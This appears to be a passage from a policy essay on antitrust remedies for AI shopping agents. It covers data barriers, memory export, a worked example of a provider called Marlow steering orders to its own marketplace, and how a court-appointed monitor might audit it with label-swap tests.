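If a remedy required an agent always to choose the lowest listed price, shops would cut their prices and raise their delivery charges. A duty to seek the best overall terms for the client is harder to evade in this way, but it requires more judgement from the monitor.

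### Barriers, exports and access

A provider that keeps several businesses can promise to stop them from sharing client data, but internal rules may not be enough to keep that promise. In 2010 the broker ITG set up a secret trading desk, Project Omega, and its compliance department wrote memos forbidding the desk to see clients' orders. Staff got live feeds of the orders anyway, without senior managers' knowledge, according to Mondaq's *SEC sanctions dark pool operator and affiliated high frequency trader*.

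Over eight months, the desk earned about $2.1 million, some of it by trading against ITG's own clients. ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid the SEC about $20.3 million, almost ten times as much. In 2018 it paid another $12 million, partly because it had again failed to protect clients' trading data (SEC (2018)). Written policies are therefore not enough. An agent provider should keep clients' budgets in a system that staff and software on the sellers' side have no technical permission to open, and the monitor should test this restriction by trying to break in.

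Letting clients move their memory to another agent makes it easier for them to leave, which makes other abuses less profitable. The exported memory should contain sizes, past purchases, returns, spending caps and connected shops, in a format that other agents can read. The AMERICA Act would similarly make the records of an advertiser's or publisher's orders its own property.

If permission to read email transferred automatically to a new agent, a fraudulent app could gain access to a client's inbox in one step. A safer export would give the new agent a list of permissions and let the client approve each one again. Approving each one takes longer, so the shop and email services should offer one screen where the client can approve them together.

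If rival agents depend on a provider's marketplace, the order should also give them access to it, with the same product data, checkout functions and response times as the provider's own agent. The AMERICA Act would require ad companies to keep their clocks within two milliseconds of official time and to publish average response times. Shopping agents don't need that precision, but without a shared record of times, a rival can't prove that the marketplace was slow.

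The OECD, a policy organisation whose members are mostly rich countries, has described further options for AI systems, such as letting regulators audit a system after the fact or demand documents on its models and training data. It also wants suppliers to be able to question or override automated decisions. For a shopping agent, a seller could ask why its orders fell by half after it stopped paying, and the monitor could rerun a sample of requests to find the cause. A right to only a written explanation would be much less useful, because a plausible explanation is easy to produce.

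### Which remedy fits which abuse

| Abuse | Structural option | What it leaves | Conduct rules to add or use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Sale of the marketplace or shop; ban on seller payments | Bias from training; deals with the new owner | Label-swap tests; duty to seek the best terms |
| Use of clients' information | Ban on serving both sides | Models already trained on the data; leaks by the agent itself | Technical barriers; access logs; retraining |
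| Manipulated fees and rankings | Neutral control of the ranking | Biased criteria; high commissions | Published fees; records of each transaction; replays |
| Common control of rivals | Ban on acting for direct competitors | High prices that separate agents reach by themselves | No pooling of rivals' data; easy overrides |
| Exclusion of rivals | Sale of the product that rivals need | A new owner that also refuses access | Equal access; exports; protection from retaliation |

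The ban on acting for direct competitors is the hardest of these to apply. Two landlords on the same street clearly compete, but a provider with a million small shops as clients can't work out which of them compete with each other. A court could limit the ban to products and areas where the provider advises a large share of sellers, and elsewhere forbid the provider to use one client's private data for another.

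### A worked example

Suppose a company called Marlow runs an assistant with 40 million users. Its agent chooses the seller for 100 million orders a year, worth $120 each on average, or $12 billion. Of these orders, 45 million go to Marlow's own marketplace, which charges sellers 8 percent. The other 55 million go to outside shops, which pay Marlow an average of 3 percent, or $198 million a year, for better placement in the agent's search.

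After an investigation, a court makes the following findings.

- Marlow has power over small sellers. A typical one would keep only 30 percent of its Marlow orders if it refused to pay.
- The agent favours Marlow's marketplace. In label-swap tests against an equally famous name, the gap is 6 percentage points, or about 6 million orders a year. Those clients pay $5 more on average, $30 million in total.
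- Placement payments change the seller in another 10 million orders, which cost clients $4 more on average, or $40 million.
- The marketplace's pricing tool uses a score that Marlow calculates from clients' budgets.
- Rival agents can buy from the marketplace on equal terms, so there is no finding of exclusion.

The $70 million total leaves out whatever sellers add to their prices to cover the placement fees.

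The court bans placement payments, orders Marlow to run the marketplace separately, and keeps the option of ordering its sale. Marlow earns about $58 million a year in commissions from favouring its own marketplace, compared with $198 million from placement payments. A sale alone would therefore leave the larger incentive in place, while a ban on payments removes it quickly and without the need to find a buyer.

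The best argument for an immediate sale is that the ban makes the marketplace more valuable to Marlow. Every million orders the agent moves there bring in $9.6 million. Without the 6-point preference, the marketplace's share should fall from 45 to about 39 percent. To recover the lost $198 million, Marlow would have to move about 21 million orders there, which would raise that share to 60 percent. A shift that large would be easy to notice, which is the main reason to try rules first. If the monitor couldn't run label-swap tests, the sale would be the better choice.

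The order has the following terms and lasts six years.

1. Marlow takes no payment or benefit from sellers that depends on the agent's choices, whatever the parties call it and whichever company receives it.
2. The marketplace has its own staff, accounts and systems. It charges sellers the same commission whether the buyer comes directly, through Marlow's agent or through a rival agent.
3. The marketplace can't use clients' budgets, rejected offers or scores based on them. Marlow retrains the pricing tool without this data within six months.
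4. The agent seeks the best overall terms for the client, and Marlow tests it every quarter against shops that the agent doesn't normally visit.
5. Clients can export their memory and a list of their permissions at any time.
6. Marlow saves a random one in 1,000 orders, with the request, the offers and the model version, for two years. That gives the monitor about 25,000 orders a quarter.
7. Marlow prepares the marketplace for a sale now, on the 90-day and 180-day schedule that the government proposed for AdX.
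8. If the label-swap gap is at least 2 points in two of any four quarters, Marlow must sell the marketplace within a year and can't open another for five years.

The court appoints the monitor and Marlow pays the bill. Sellers can complain in confidence, and Marlow has to justify to the monitor any worse treatment of a seller that has complained.

The order also needs a penalty for breaches. A hidden 2-point preference would earn Marlow about $19 million a year. If the monitor has a one-in-four chance of finding it in a given year, a penalty below $77 million would not deter Marlow.

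### What the monitor checks each quarter

| Measure | How the monitor gets it | When the monitor investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the marketplace | 20,000 requests, each run under Marlow's name and an equally famous one | Gap of 2 points |
| Marketplace's share of orders | Marlow's order records | Above 42 percent after the first two quarters |
| Clients' costs | 2,000 random orders that the monitor repeats through two rival agents within the hour | More than $1 above rivals on average |
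| Payments from sellers | Marlow's accounts against those of 200 sellers | Any payment missing from Marlow's accounts |
| Use of budgets | Access logs, attempted break-ins and planted budgets | Any access by the marketplace, or a price gap too large for chance |
| Ease of leaving | 100 volunteers who move to another agent | Median time above one hour, or missing data |

The sample sizes determine how much the monitor can conclude. With 20,000 requests, the gap has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so a fair agent is very unlikely to produce a measured gap of 2 points. If the cost difference has a standard deviation of $15 across orders, then 2,000 orders give a margin of about 66 cents. The monitor could miss a difference of 30 cents, even though it would cost clients $30 million a year. It should therefore combine quarterly results, which would narrow the margin to 33 cents after a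 year.

The market share is only a warning sign. It could rise because the marketplace cut its prices, and punishing Marlow for that would hurt clients.

### How Marlow might get round the order

Marlow might keep charging sellers for placement by calling the payments fees for "analytics" or cloud services. The monitor should compare what sellers pay for these services with what companies that don't sell through the agent pay. If a shoe shop pays $50,000 a year for a service that a dentist gets for $5,000, the extra $45,000 is probably for placement.

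Marlow could also start buying and reselling goods, much as German brokers started trading with their own clients. It would then earn a retail margin instead of a commission, and the agent might favour those goods. The order should count these sales as part of the marketplace and include them in the label-swap tests.

A subtler method is to prompt clients to choose the marketplace themselves. If the agent asks "Would you like this from Marlow with free returns?" and the client says yes, the order is recorded as one where the client named Marlow. The monitor should read a sample of conversations and treat an order as delegated if the agent mentioned the marketplace first. BaFin avoided a similar loophole by applying its ban even to orders in which the client names the venue.

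The label-swap test may also miss a preference that doesn't depend on the name. Marlow could train the agent to put a high value on next-day delivery, which Marlow's marketplace offers more often than its rivals do. To check this, the monitor can vary the delivery time on identical products and estimate how much extra the agent will pay to get a product one day sooner. It can then compare that figure with what clients pay for faster delivery when they choose it themselves.

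Finally, Marlow could take months to answer requests for data and argue over every definition. The order should give it ten working days to answer and set any figure it doesn't supply at the value least favourable to Marlow. This is harsh, but Marlow controls most of the evidence and gains from delay.

### Should regulators act before a provider becomes powerful?

One argument against early structural rules is that clients would lose quick fixes when a purchase goes wrong. A company that runs both the agent and the shop can fix a failed checkout in a day, while two separate companies may argue about whose fault it was. This benefit is larger now than it will be later, because agents still struggle with checkout and refunds.

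The market is also unsettled. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from a law and economics think tank, argues that AI services may not develop as earlier platforms did. People gain little directly when others use the same model, and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic grew despite the data that large technology firms already had. ICLE warns that early rules could discourage innovation. Its argument is stronger for AI models than for shopping agents, because an agent that brings sellers more buyers may get better terms from them.

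The main argument against waiting is that remedies can take years. The government sued Google in January 2023, and websites may not get full access to AdX until 2028. Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open to competition is far easier than reopening it, and that authorities may need to consider structural separation more often. They also list reasons the danger may pass, including cheaper computing and better open models.

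The consultancy Fideres points out that the three leading consumer AI models' combined share of use rose from about 85 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. These figures end in May 2026, before Muse appeared, and measure use rather than purchases. Fideres thinks existing law is sufficient if authorities act early and seek interim measures, as the European Commission did over WhatsApp. The Commission's interim order supports this argument because it came less than eight months after Meta announced its ban.

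The choice between an early split and lighter rules depends on how likely a provider is to stay powerful. Suppose a regulator expects that Marlow, if it kept its power and nobody intervened, would cost clients $70 million a year for five years, or $350 million in total. An early split would cost $250 million in new systems, lost convenience and legal fees. Even if it prevented all the harm, it would be worthwhile only if Marlow had at least a 71 percent chance of keeping its power for those five years. Lighter rules that cost $10 million a year and prevent half the harm are worthwhile at 29 percent. Muse passed ChatGPT in Apple's app ranking within ten days, so a 71 percent chance seems too high for any provider today, but 29 percent doesn't.

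Some rules cost little enough to introduce now for any agent with, say, ten million users. Providers should save a random sample of decisions, let clients export their memory, keep separate accounts for any marketplace they own, and disclose every payment from sellers. A ban on price-parity clauses, which stop shops from charging less elsewhere, is easiest to introduce before providers sign them with thousands of sellers. Fideres expects dominant providers to demand such clauses, because shoppers will avoid an agent if they can find lower prices without it.

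A regulator should issue a conduct order only when it has evidence that the provider has harmed clients or rivals. Under antitrust law, it would also need evidence of market power, for instance that ordinary sellers would lose more than half of their agent-driven sales if they refused the agent. After a single bad label-swap result, the regulator should ask the provider for a correction, since the provider may not have known about the bias.

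To justify a forced sale, a regulator needs evidence that lesser rules won't work. The strongest evidence would be a preference in the agent's decisions that returns after the provider has corrected it, or a provider that keeps its clients for two or three years while audits show that they pay more than rivals' clients. A regulator would also have a good case if the provider's documents showed that it expected to profit from steering that no monitor could measure. Rapid growth in users would not be enough, because people also choose agents that serve them well.
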